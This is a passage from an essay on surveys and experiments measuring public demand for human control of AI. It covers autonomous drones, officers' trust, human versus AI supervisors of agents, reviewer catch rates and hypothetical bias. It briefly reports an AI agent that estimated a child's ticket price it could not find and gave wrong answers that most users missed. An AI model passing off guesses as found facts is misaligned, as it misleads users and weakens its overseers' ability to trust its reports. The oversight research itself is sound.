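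The researchers combined that statement with two others into a measure of principled opposition, and tested how well it predicted average support for the six uses. Once they accounted for other attitudes, it predicted almost nothing. The best predictor was whether people thought AI benefits society. Each extra point on that seven-point scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. Principled opposition did predict support for the autonomous weapon, but less strongly than perceived benefits did. People one standard deviation above average in principled opposition rated the weapon 0.17 points lower, while those one standard deviation above average in perceived benefits rated it 0.74 points higher. The researchers expect that principled opposition would have been a stronger predictor if they had described an offensive weapon.

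These are correlations, and some may come from the way people answer surveys. People who saw more risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and his colleagues suggest that some respondents want their own country to have AI because they fear it. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers on most questions, which would also exaggerate the link between perceived benefits and support.

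The averages in the table leave out people who had no opinion. In China, 6.6% said they couldn't assess any of the six uses, compared with 28.5% in France. These people tended to have stronger principled objections than those who answered, so support is probably a little lower than these averages, especially in France.

### Telling people how often each drone makes mistakes

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested how much the demand for a human depends on errors. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander can attack a suspected training camp in a village with one of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for the remote-controlled drone, while a computer program chooses it for the autonomous one. Everyone read that either drone might mistake civilians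 for insurgents, then said which one the commander should use.

The researchers randomly varied what people knew about that risk. Only 7% of those who had no figures chose the autonomous drone. The other percentages in the table are approximate because they are calculated from that 7% and the published odds ratios.

| What respondents read about the risk of misidentifying civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
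|---|---|
| No figures | 7% |
| The same for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 66% |

When the two drones were equally error-prone, about 87% of people still wanted the human pilot. But for many people this preference was not strong, and they would give up the pilot for a modest reduction in risk. In the bail experiment by Bansak and Paulson, where the judge and the algorithm had the same error rates on average, people chose the judge only 54% of the time.

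A much larger reduction persuaded hardly anyone else, and the small difference between the last two groups could easily be chance. The AI's share of choices also levelled off in the invented population with 25% refusers. About a third of Americans still chose the pilot when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians, but they may not all be refusers. Each person made only one choice, some may have disbelieved the figures, and the researchers kept the risks fairly low so that the strike would seem plausible. Even people who opposed any strike had to pick a drone.

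Another group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. They were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. In the Danish medical experiment, responsibility mattered more than anything else. The results may differ because the Danes could choose systems in which the AI itself was responsible, whereas Americans may have assumed that an officer would answer for either drone. However, when the researchers asked another sample directly, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone. That belief didn't predict which drone they preferred.

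The evidence on human dignity is weaker. A month after the experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the same people how much they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and that an automated execution would violate a prisoner's dignity more seriously than one carried out by a human. People who agreed more strongly were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But the statement about killing is close to a direct rejection of autonomous weapons, so the result may have little to do with dignity. In the separate sample, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone and being killed by the other, though 41% thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing.

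*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to a February 2026 summary by Peace Research Center Prague, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded to the risk in similar ways, and support was highest in China. The type of enemy had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the American results depended on the insurgents in the story. The summary doesn't give the size of the effects, so it doesn't show whether a third of Germans or Brazilians would also insist on a pilot.

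### How much of the demand is about errors

In the American experiment, the share who wanted a human pilot fell from 93% when respondents saw no figures to about 34% when they were told the autonomous drone was much safer. By that measure, a little under two thirds of the demand for a human came from concern about the drone's performance. At most, the third of the public who still wanted the pilot could have objected on principle.

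Before people see any figures, many assume that the machine is worse. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 300 other Americans to guess how likely each drone was to misidentify its target, and the guesses averaged about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Reading that the risks were equal raised support for the autonomous drone by only about six points, which wasn't enough to win most people over. Most of the change came when people read that the remote-controlled drone was riskier, so many of those who switched probably did value a human decision, but valued civilian lives more.

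People's explanations for their views are a poor guide to how they will choose. Most opponents of autonomous weapons in Carpenter's survey gave moral reasons, and in a 2020 Ipsos poll that Rosendorf and his co-authors cite, 66% of opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line, while 42% worried about technical failures. In the drone experiment, however, most people who got no figures and chose the pilot wrote about mistakes. Unlike Carpenter's respondents, they had just read that civilians might be wrongly identified as targets, which probably made them think of mistakes.

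The experiment compared only a human who decides with an AI that decides alone. A commander could also have an AI propose targets and an officer approve them. If that arrangement made as few mistakes as the autonomous drone, many of the people who gave up the human pilot for the drone might prefer it. If the officer sometimes overruled the AI wrongly, they would again have to choose between human control and fewer mistakes, but with fewer lives at stake.

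### What officers want

Military officers know more about combat than the public does, and they may have to use these systems. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in October 2023 with senior officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI that the army was using in a large war, and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the AI's purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the number of soldiers saved.

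On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust in AI was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted AI less when humans operated it manually than when control was shared, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. Raising the AI's precision from moderate to the maximum increased trust from 0.59 to 0.70. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest, but the range was very wide, from no more than two deaths to hundreds or more. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. The use of similar AI by China or Russia made no clear difference.

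Lushenko defines trust as an expectation that the technology will perform reliably. An officer can expect a weapon to work perfectly and still believe that a human should decide whom it kills, so low trust is mainly evidence of a performance objection. The officers' comments suggest both kinds of objection. One wanted to see "precision above 95 percent" before accepting a strike system without an accountable human. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

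None of these studies gave soldiers and civilians the same detailed choices. Both groups care a lot about civilian deaths and are wary of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Carpenter found that service members, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons even more than other Americans did, and that people on active duty were more opposed than their own families. But a sample of 1,000 adults would normally include only a handful of people on active duty, so the comparison with their families is very uncertain. Lushenko's officers are a better source on military opinion, though senior officers at war colleges aren't typical of the troops who would be near the weapons.

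### Choosing with a fixed budget

Participatory value evaluation is another method that forces people to make trade-offs. The Dutch government has used it to consult citizens on COVID-19 restrictions, transport and flood protection. Participants take the role of a decision-maker. They see a list of measures with the cost and effects of each, choose a set that fits within a budget, and explain their choices in writing.

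Building a package is closer to what a minister does than choosing between the ready-made options in a choice experiment, and it shows what people leave out when they can't afford everything. But if every participant sees the same cost for human control, the researcher can't tell how demand would change with the cost. The researcher also can't work out how many extra errors people would accept unless the errors vary too.

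In 2023, 1,980 Australians used this method to design two autonomous military systems. Their budget covered about a quarter of the available improvements. For a submarine that clears mines, 31% left it fully autonomous, 61% required it to get permission only when it was less than 99% certain, and 7% required it to get permission every time. For a drone that drops bombs, 28% chose human-assisted decision-making, while 40% chose video recordings of the bombings.

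72% of participants left human assistance out of a drone that kills people, far more than most polls about autonomous weapons would suggest. They had read that the drone hit its intended target 98% of the time, and many preferred to spend the money on features such as spare batteries or emergency communications. However, every package started with an autonomous drone, which participants could not reject or replace with a piloted one. A third of them had said beforehand that they opposed autonomous systems that select and attack targets. The exercise shows how people would improve such a drone but doesn't measure how many would refuse to have it.

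### What respondents cannot know about combat

Survey designers can tell respondents that a drone misidentifies a certain percentage of its targets, but nobody can guarantee that error rate in the next war. The enemy will disguise its fighters, jam signals and learn what confuses the software. Even afterwards, the two sides may disagree about which of the dead were civilians. A respondent who still insists on a human pilot may expect the stated risks to be wrong in combat.

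Respondents also can't know what the human would do. *Beyond Killer Robots* cites reports that American forces used AI to select targets in Iran in 2026 and struck an unprecedented number in a short time. An officer who approves targets at that pace may have seconds for each one. People who ask for a human probably imagine somebody with time to look at the evidence and refuse. Researchers could test whether this time matters to respondents by telling some that the officer has ten seconds per target and others ten minutes. If respondents value the officer with ten seconds almost as much, they care more about having a human present than about meaningful human control.

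A survey question about a single strike cannot capture some of the wider effects of autonomous weapons. These weapons might save soldiers' lives in a current war but also make a government quicker to start another. They might also keep working when an enemy cuts the link to a pilot, so a ban would put a country at a disadvantage if its opponents ignored it. Respondents can have reasonable opinions about these possibilities, but a survey cannot establish how likely they are.

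Most survey respondents will also never be near a target. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked Americans about a strike on a Nigerian village, and Jungherr and his colleagues didn't survey any country with an active war on its territory, such as Ukraine. The villagers would have the most to lose from a mistaken strike. They might care less than Americans do about who chooses the target, or they might want a human pilot because a human could see them and hold fire.

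## Supervising and regulating AI systems

When an AI agent does a job, people can still approve its consequential actions in advance, stop it while it is running, or audit its work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that can pick out museum tickets online but waits for the user's approval before paying. Before anyone uses a new system, someone has to decide whether its developer may release it.

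Human approval of AI agents' actions is already common. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* cites a 2026 survey of AI engineering in which 65% of teams using agents let them write data only with a human in the loop, while 25% let them do it alone. A second AI could also do the checking, probably faster than a person. A choice experiment could measure how much people would give up to have a human do it instead.

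The four degrees of human control cover approving actions and stopping an agent, but they fit audits and release decisions poorly, because supervisors doing that work aren't deciding on any single action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "over the loop" for a person who sets an AI's objectives and reviews its overall performance.

### Why supervision is harder to ask about than a diagnosis

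Most adults have waited for a diagnosis, but few have watched anyone supervise an AI agent, so survey respondents have to guess how long the supervisor spends on each action and how many mistakes they catch. A question about supervision also needs two error rates for each option, one for the agent and one for whoever checks it, while a question about a diagnosis needs only one.

If a bank employs people to check the AI agent that moves its customers' money, every customer is safer, including those who would have refused to pay for the checks. Each customer therefore has a reason to let the others pay. This problem doesn't arise when a patient pays for a doctor to read her scan, because she gets the reading herself. When an agent affects many people, researchers should ask whether the public supports a rule that applies to everyone.

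### What polls find

In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Respondents didn't have to give up anything to agree, and the statement didn't specify how the switch would work, including whether a person or another AI would operate it.

Other questions in the same poll show how much answers depend on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. A researcher who offers only "a person supervises" and "nobody supervises" will probably find very strong support for human supervision, and will learn little about whether people would accept a good AI supervisor.

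Most US adults support outside checks on AI even after hearing the arguments against them. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 US adults a briefing and the best arguments from both sides. Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, but 79% still wanted AI programs that make life-changing decisions to pass a government test before use, and 78% wanted the government to audit programs already in use. The figures in 2024 were 81% and 77%, so these opinions were steadier than Swiss opinion on who should make decisions. British answers are similar. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators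 could stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm.

People also want supervision of individual decisions. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten Americans would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patients are treated first. None of these questions included a choice between a human supervisor and an AI one.

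### The seven-country experiment on AI rules

The political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran a much larger experiment for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and war, after reading about the benefits and risks of AI in that setting. The proposals differed in three ways:

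- They aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms developed them.
- They regulated AI at either the national or the international level.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, which pulls the averages towards 50%. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time.

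The preference for safety was similar in policing, war and the workplace. People favoured government over firms in policing and war but had no clear preference between them in the workplace. They favoured international rules most strongly for war. Preferences differed more between countries than between these settings.

| Country | Aim | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
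| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, while left-wing and right-wing respondents gave similar answers. People with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs had a preference for safety that was 8.5 points weaker, and a preference for government that was 8.6 points stronger, than people with none of these.

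The experiment measures who people want to govern AI, not whether they want a human to supervise it. A government could require companies to check their agents with another AI, and a company could voluntarily have people approve every action. Someone who prefers government rules may not mind whether the checker is human. The proposals also didn't include a price or an accident rate, so the 12 points don't measure how much people would give up for safety.

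### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to vary whether a human or an AI supervises the same system, so none has measured how much people would give up to keep a human in that job.

The closest choice experiment dates from December 2019, well before ChatGPT. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. An administrator processed each application, with an algorithm making 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of "the decision". For visas and for parking permits that left officials little discretion, people preferred the largest human share, 75%. For parking permits that gave officials a lot of discretion, they preferred a human share of only 25%. Accuracy and cost mattered more to people than the human share in every case.

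Horvath and colleagues found little evidence that people valued human involvement more when the algorithm was less accurate, which is surprising if people wanted administrators mainly to catch its mistakes. But respondents were given only the algorithm's accuracy, not the accuracy of the algorithm and administrator together. The phrase "50% of the decision" is also ambiguous, since it could mean half of the applications or half the say in each one.

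Two other studies keep the supervisor human and vary who is supervised or held accountable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked 978 people in China about an AI that calculates welfare payments. Respondents saw the system as slightly more legitimate when the officials who operate it had to answer for its decisions than when its developers or the AI itself did. Those held accountable had to answer to citizens, experts or political leaders. Paoli (2026), in *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, registered a plan to compare people who oversee a human with people who oversee an AI.

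### How many errors human reviewers catch

People who ask for a human supervisor probably expect that person to catch the AI's mistakes, but reviewers miss many of them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Reviewers could also do harm by rejecting correct figures. Only 21% accepted one that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical rule.

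Offering a bonus to the most accurate reviewers didn't help. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. Trained auditors might do better than these online workers, who were doing an unfamiliar task, but expertise doesn't ensure that people correct AI errors. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

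Checking an agent's work is harder than checking a single figure because the mistake may have happened many steps earlier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve employees of a technology company to use Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed. In a second study, twelve people judged finished answers and recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong ones, depending on how the screen presented the agent's work. A redesigned screen in a third study helped people find errors faster but didn't make their judgments meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The samples are tiny and the agent in the second study ran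 on an old model, so the percentages may not be typical.

AI reviewers miss errors too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of files that instruct AI agents. Humans raised a concern that the AI had missed in 78% of the AI-written files that both had reviewed. An AI supervisor could therefore catch more errors overall than a person and still miss some that a person would see.

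A respondent who would wait a week for a human to approve an agent's actions may be assuming that the reviewer catches nearly every problem. If the reviewer actually catches half, she would be waiting for more protection than she would get.

### A choice design for supervising an agent

Suppose a national benefits office uses an AI agent to start, change and stop people's payments. Without checks, the agent would make 40 harmful errors per 10,000 actions, such as cutting off someone entitled to support. Respondents choose between two ways of supervising the agent, either of which would apply to everyone.

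| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Share of actions a person approves first | None; 10%; 50%; all. A second AI checks the rest |
| Harmful errors that get past the checks, per 10,000 actions | 4 (the checks catch 90% of errors); 12 (they catch 70%); 20 (they catch 50%); 28 (they catch 30%) |
| Delay before an action takes effect | None; 1 day; 3 days; 7 days |
| Who can halt the agent | A manager at the office; an inspector at an independent regulator; a monitoring AI |

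The catch rates cover roughly the range that experiments have found for people and for AI. The introduction should state that all the checks block the same number of correct actions and that any person or AI that can halt the agent can do so equally fast. Otherwise, respondents may choose a monitoring AI for its speed or a person for their common sense.

As with the cancer questions, the researcher can leave out the error row for a random half of the sample, who learn only that the agent makes 40 errors before any checks. With invented results, the weights might be:

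| | Catch rate hidden | Catch rate stated |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves all actions, instead of a second AI checking all of them | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Each day of delay | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Each extra harmful error per 10,000 actions | not shown | −0.04 |

People would wait five days to have a person approve everything when the catch rate is hidden (1.0 / 0.2), but only two when it is stated (0.4 / 0.2). The three-day difference reflects a wish for safety, because people assumed a person would catch errors. The remaining two days reflect a wish for human authority, together with anything else people associate with a human, such as having someone to blame.

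People who saw the catch rate would also accept up to 10 extra harmful errors per 10,000 actions to have a person approve everything (0.4 / 0.04). If the second AI caught 90% of errors and missed 4, they would on average still prefer a person who caught 70% and missed 12, but not one who caught 50% and missed 20. A researcher who didn't show people the catch rate could easily conclude that they wanted the person in both cases.

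To look for refusers, the researcher should include one pair that compares a person who approves everything, lets 28 errors through and takes seven days with a second AI that lets 4 through with no delay. The same human inspector should be able to halt the agent in both options, since some people may be happy for an AI to check the work as long as a person can stop the agent. Testing this means studying the share of approvals and the power to halt together. With 4 × 3 = 12 combinations and eight questions per person, the usual rule gives a minimum of 375 people for each half of the sample.

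Approving everything also takes a lot of work. After the first few tables, the reviewers in Beck and colleagues' study spent about 48 seconds on each one. At that pace, 10,000 approvals would take 133 hours, and a reviewer who caught half of the 40 errors would spend nearly seven hours per error prevented. A version of the survey with a tax could show whether people think this review is worth paying for.

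Release decisions need separate questions because a regulator makes them once for a whole system. Respondents could choose whether company staff, government inspectors or an AI should run the tests and give the final approval, with different delays before the public can use the system. Too few dangerous systems are known to have reached an inspector for anyone to say what share inspectors would stop, so the researcher could ask some respondents to suppose that they would stop five in ten, and others to suppose nine in ten. If both groups would accept the same delay to have human inspectors, their preference probably has little to do with how well the inspectors perform.

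## Checking survey answers against real choices

A respondent who says she would wait two days for a person to approve her benefit payment might change her mind when her rent is due. Researchers in other fields have spent decades measuring this difference between stated and real choices, which they call hypothetical bias. They usually ask people what they would pay for something, have the same people or a similar group actually pay for it, and divide the stated average by the real one. A ratio of 2 means people say they would pay twice as much as they do.

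### How large the bias has been

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 of these ratios from 28 studies. The median was 1.35, but a few very large ratios, up to 25, raised the mean to 2.60. For example, the invented ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8 have a median of 1.35 and a mean of 2.63. Without the 8, the mean would be about 1.3.

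Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in a larger analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*. Across 462 ratios of stated to actual payment from 87 studies, the mean was 2.11 and the median was 1.41. They conclude that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two, which is true of the mean, but in half of the comparisons the overstatement was 41% or less.

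*The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) reports the highest average. Across 84 comparisons from all fields, stated values averaged 3.2 times real ones. The mean ratio was 6.0 for environmental goods but only 1.75 for health, which had nine comparisons. In one environmental study, men said they would give an average of $72.22 to protect rainforest but gave $6.14. When Kanya and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise comparisons, the overall ratio fell to 1.79.

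The analyses also differ in which studies they include. Murphy and colleagues left out studies that used different types of question for the survey and the real payment, because that change could itself produce a gap between the two. Kanya and colleagues included such studies, and about 90% of their health comparisons changed the question type. Most of the health comparisons were also about preventive products such as mosquito nets, which have little in common with a diagnosis.

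In the earlier examples, a patient valued a human decision at $60. Each ratio implies a different real value.

| Estimate | Ratio | Real value of a stated $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, median | 1.35 | $44 |
| Atozou and colleagues, median | 1.41 | $43 |
| Kanya and colleagues, health, mean | 1.75 | $34 |
| Kanya and colleagues, all fields, weighted | 1.79 | $34 |
| Atozou and colleagues, mean | 2.11 | $28 |
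| Murphy and colleagues, mean | 2.60 | $23 |
| Kanya and colleagues, all fields, mean | 3.2 | $19 |

If a clinic charged $30 extra for a human reading, she would buy it according to the first four rows but not the last three.

The medians may not suit larger amounts, because Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grows with the amount people state, and half of the stated amounts in their data were below about $7. Their simplest equation converts a stated $60 to about $20. That figure is rough. For a stated $32.50, the same equation gives a ratio of stated to real value of about 2.7, but elsewhere the paper gives 2. Part of the pattern may also be an artefact, because a study in which people happen to name high amounts will have both a high stated value and a high ratio, even if larger sums don't make people exaggerate more.

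### Why trade-offs hold up better than totals

Most of these ratios describe the total value of one thing, such as a mosquito net, but the $60 is the difference in value between a doctor's diagnosis and an AI's. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed nearly sixty studies that compared choice experiments with more realistic choices. Many found that people overstated how often they would buy something and what they would pay for it in total, but not how much of one attribute they would give up for another. In an experiment by Lusk and Schroeder, for example, people exaggerated how likely they were to buy a beef steak, but their answers about how much more they would pay for a better one showed no significant bias.

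This makes sense if people exaggerate about both options equally. Suppose a patient would really pay $40 for an AI reading and $100 for a human one. In a survey she adds $50 to each, which gives $90 and $150. Both totals are wrong, but the difference is still $60. If she instead treated survey money as worth half as much as her own, she would say $80 and $200, and the difference would double to $120.

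The errors also don't cancel if she exaggerates only her preference for the human. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, whose work Haghani and colleagues describe, found significant bias in trade-offs when people chose contributions to a wildlife campaign, but none when the choice had no moral side. They suggest that people overstate what they would pay for ethical goods partly because this makes them feel good about themselves. Someone who thinks a decent person would want a human judge could exaggerate in the same way, which would affect the attribute the researcher wants to measure.

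The size of the bias also varies between fields. In health, seven of the ten studies found little or none. Nine of the ten compared survey answers with real decisions, such as whether elderly people used hip protectors and which drugs doctors prescribed for alcoholism. This is encouraging for surveys about medical AI, but in all ten studies the same people provided both sides of the comparison, and they may have tried to be consistent. The health surveys also predicted who would accept something better than who would turn it down, which is a weakness when counting people who would refuse an AI.

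In transport, 12 of the 14 studies found significant bias, often in the opposite direction. People valued their time less in surveys than when they really had to wait or pay. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, the stated value of avoiding an unexpected wait was 70% of the real one. This matters for surveys that measure demand for humans in days of waiting. If women in the Australian breast screening survey underestimated their dislike of waiting to the same extent, getting results seven days sooner, rather than 10, would compensate them for losing one specialist. However, waiting for a cancer result may be very different from waiting in a laboratory.

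### Experiments with AI and real money

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people who say they prefer human work will pay for it. They had 654 Americans read a short story that the AI model GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half learned that an AI wrote it, and the other half believed that Brown did. The story broke off in the middle, and participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random price draw gave them a reason to answer truthfully.

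People who thought an AI wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but both groups offered about 18 cents on average to finish it, with a difference of 0.2 cents. They also offered about the same amount of work. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made almost no difference to what they offered.

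The experiment doesn't show that people are insincere when they say they want human work, because nobody in it chose between a human story and an AI one. Each person saw a single label and named a price halfway through the story, when they may have wanted to know how it ended. The 36.6%, by contrast, were comparing two imagined stories. That group also had only about 240 people, too few to rule out a modest difference in payments, and an AI story can't harm its reader as a wrong diagnosis can.

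The experiment raises a problem for choice experiments, which always show the human and the AI side by side. A hospital that switches to AI may simply tell patients that an AI will read their scans. Patients who aren't shown a human option may object less than the survey predicts.

In two other experiments with real money, people chose between a human and a machine, with opposite results. Participants in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment earned tokens by luck, effort and talent, then chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the tokens between themselves and another player. They chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. The share was nearly the same, 63% to 64%, whether or not the human could see which of two paintings each player preferred and so favour players with similar taste. The researchers had expected people to choose the algorithm mainly to avoid a biased human.

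*People prefer moral discretion to algorithms* (Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2022) found that people preferred a human who could use discretion. In the first study, 60 students worked in pairs to earn a shared sum, and chance doubled one partner's earnings. Other participants had already picked a rule for dividing such sums, which the workers didn't know. The workers could pay a small fee to have their sum divided by a human, who would see their results and could replace the rule, or by a computer, which had to apply it. Of the workers, 55% paid for the human, 18% paid for the computer, and the rest paid for neither.

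The machines in the two experiments were very different. Chugunova and Luhan described theirs as making a fair division based on the views of several hundred people who had considered the same tasks, and the alternative was one stranger instructed to be fair. In the other experiment, the computer could only apply an unknown rule, even if the rule suited the case badly, while the human could correct it. In both experiments, most people who expressed a preference may have chosen whichever option seemed more likely to treat their own case fairly. The fee probably mattered too, because it let people with no real preference stay out of the count, whereas Chugunova and Luhan's participants had to choose one.

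A researcher could separately vary whether a human or an AI decides and whether the decider must follow a fixed rule or may depart from it. A survey about judges could vary the same two attributes.

Choosing the algorithm also didn't mean that people liked its decisions. Chugunova and Luhan's participants were slightly more satisfied with the human decisions. The algorithm picked each division at random, using the survey answers as probabilities, so it could leave one kind of token alone and split another without following a consistent principle. Participants reacted very badly to divisions that fitted no idea of fairness. A survey or a one-off choice measures what people expect from a decider, and they may want something else after experiencing its decisions.

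Revealed preferences can rest on wrong expectations, even when people pay for what they choose. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants could buy forecasts of share prices. They bid the most for forecasts from an algorithm, although in the first experiment those were the least accurate on offer. In a second experiment, participants kept overpaying after repeated feedback on how much the advice had helped them.

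A clinic that offers both kinds of reading, or an online service that settles disputes between buyers and sellers, could provide a much better test than stories or tokens. Its customers would need to see the same accuracy, cost and waiting time as the survey respondents. Otherwise, a gap between survey answers and real choices might only mean that the two groups had different ideas of how good the AI was.

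### Comparing a survey with a real vote

People vote for a law that requires human judges, or for the politicians who pass it, and everyone shares the cost. A referendum is therefore a better benchmark than a purchase, such as the referendum Vossler and Watson studied in *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*.

In November 2010, Middleborough, Massachusetts, voted on a property tax increase to pay for open space, recreation and the protection of its water supply. Before the vote, Vossler and Watson mailed registered voters a survey on the same proposal. Supporters had kept the proposal quiet to avoid stirring up opposition, and only 6% of respondents in the first wave knew that a vote was coming. After the researchers checked who had voted, 508 respondents remained, a response rate of 35%.

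| Group | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| The real vote | 53.5% |
| All survey respondents | 50.7% |
| Respondents who thought the survey might influence policy | 57.4% |
| Respondents who thought it would have no influence | 25.6% |

If anything, the survey understated support. The overall gap of about three points could easily be due to chance, but in three of the town's six precincts the survey estimate was significantly too low. In one, 41.5% of respondents were in favour, compared with 52.4% of voters. After Vossler and Watson removed respondents who thought the survey would have no influence, the survey results did not differ significantly from the vote in any precinct.

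They conclude that researchers should take into account whether respondents believe a survey matters. That seems right, but removing the sceptics isn't a fair comparison, because people who distrust the town hall also vote. If the sceptics had opposed the tax as strongly at the polls as in the survey, the full sample would have been the better forecast. The real result fell between the survey figures with and without the sceptics, which is another reason to report both.

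Surveys about laws on human control may understate public support, because respondents who think that nobody will read the survey may reject any new tax, even one that would pay for the human judges they want. Halving the tax that people say they would pay, to correct for the exaggerated demand usually found in surveys about purchases, would have made the estimate worse in Middleborough.

### What reduces the bias

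Researchers have developed several remedies, and on average studies that use them come closer to real behaviour. In the data from Atozou and colleagues, the mean ratio was 1.42 with a remedy and 2.52 without one, and the medians were 1.08 and 1.58. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and found less bias in choice experiments and in surveys that warned respondents about the bias, asked how certain they were, or tried to make their answers count. But researchers chose which studies got a remedy, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the improvement. Atozou and colleagues also found that remedies work better for private goods than for public ones, so they may help less in surveys about laws.

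The second part of Haghani and colleagues' *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* covers 56 tests of such remedies. Only about half compared the corrected answers with realistic choices. The others counted a remedy as successful if it lowered the amounts people stated, which makes sense only if people were exaggerating. Nobody knows whether people exaggerate when asked about human control, and Middleborough shows that the error can go the other way.

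The remedy researchers have tested most often is cheap talk, which means warning respondents before the questions that people often choose differently in real life. It usually lowers stated amounts, but the evidence is weaker in studies that compare survey answers with real choices. Moser and colleagues made that comparison for apples in a field experiment, and found that cheap talk moved most estimates in the right direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. Silva and colleagues found that it worked only for people who considered the task easy, and respondents may not find questions with six attributes easy. In a survey about human control, the warning also shouldn't say that people overstate their preference for humans, since that would suggest the answer.

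With certainty questions, researchers ask people after each choice how sure they are. Champ and colleagues found that people promised more in donations than others really gave, but that the gap was no longer significant when only very certain promises counted. In choice experiments, researchers often treat an uncertain answer as a vote for the present arrangement. This is risky here because the present arrangement usually involves a human. A patient who hesitantly chose an AI would count as choosing a doctor, and the correction would increase the apparent demand for human control. It is safer to estimate the weights with and without the uncertain answers and report both. Beck and colleagues, who tested three ways of using certainty answers, warn that choosing the wrong one can make the bias worse.

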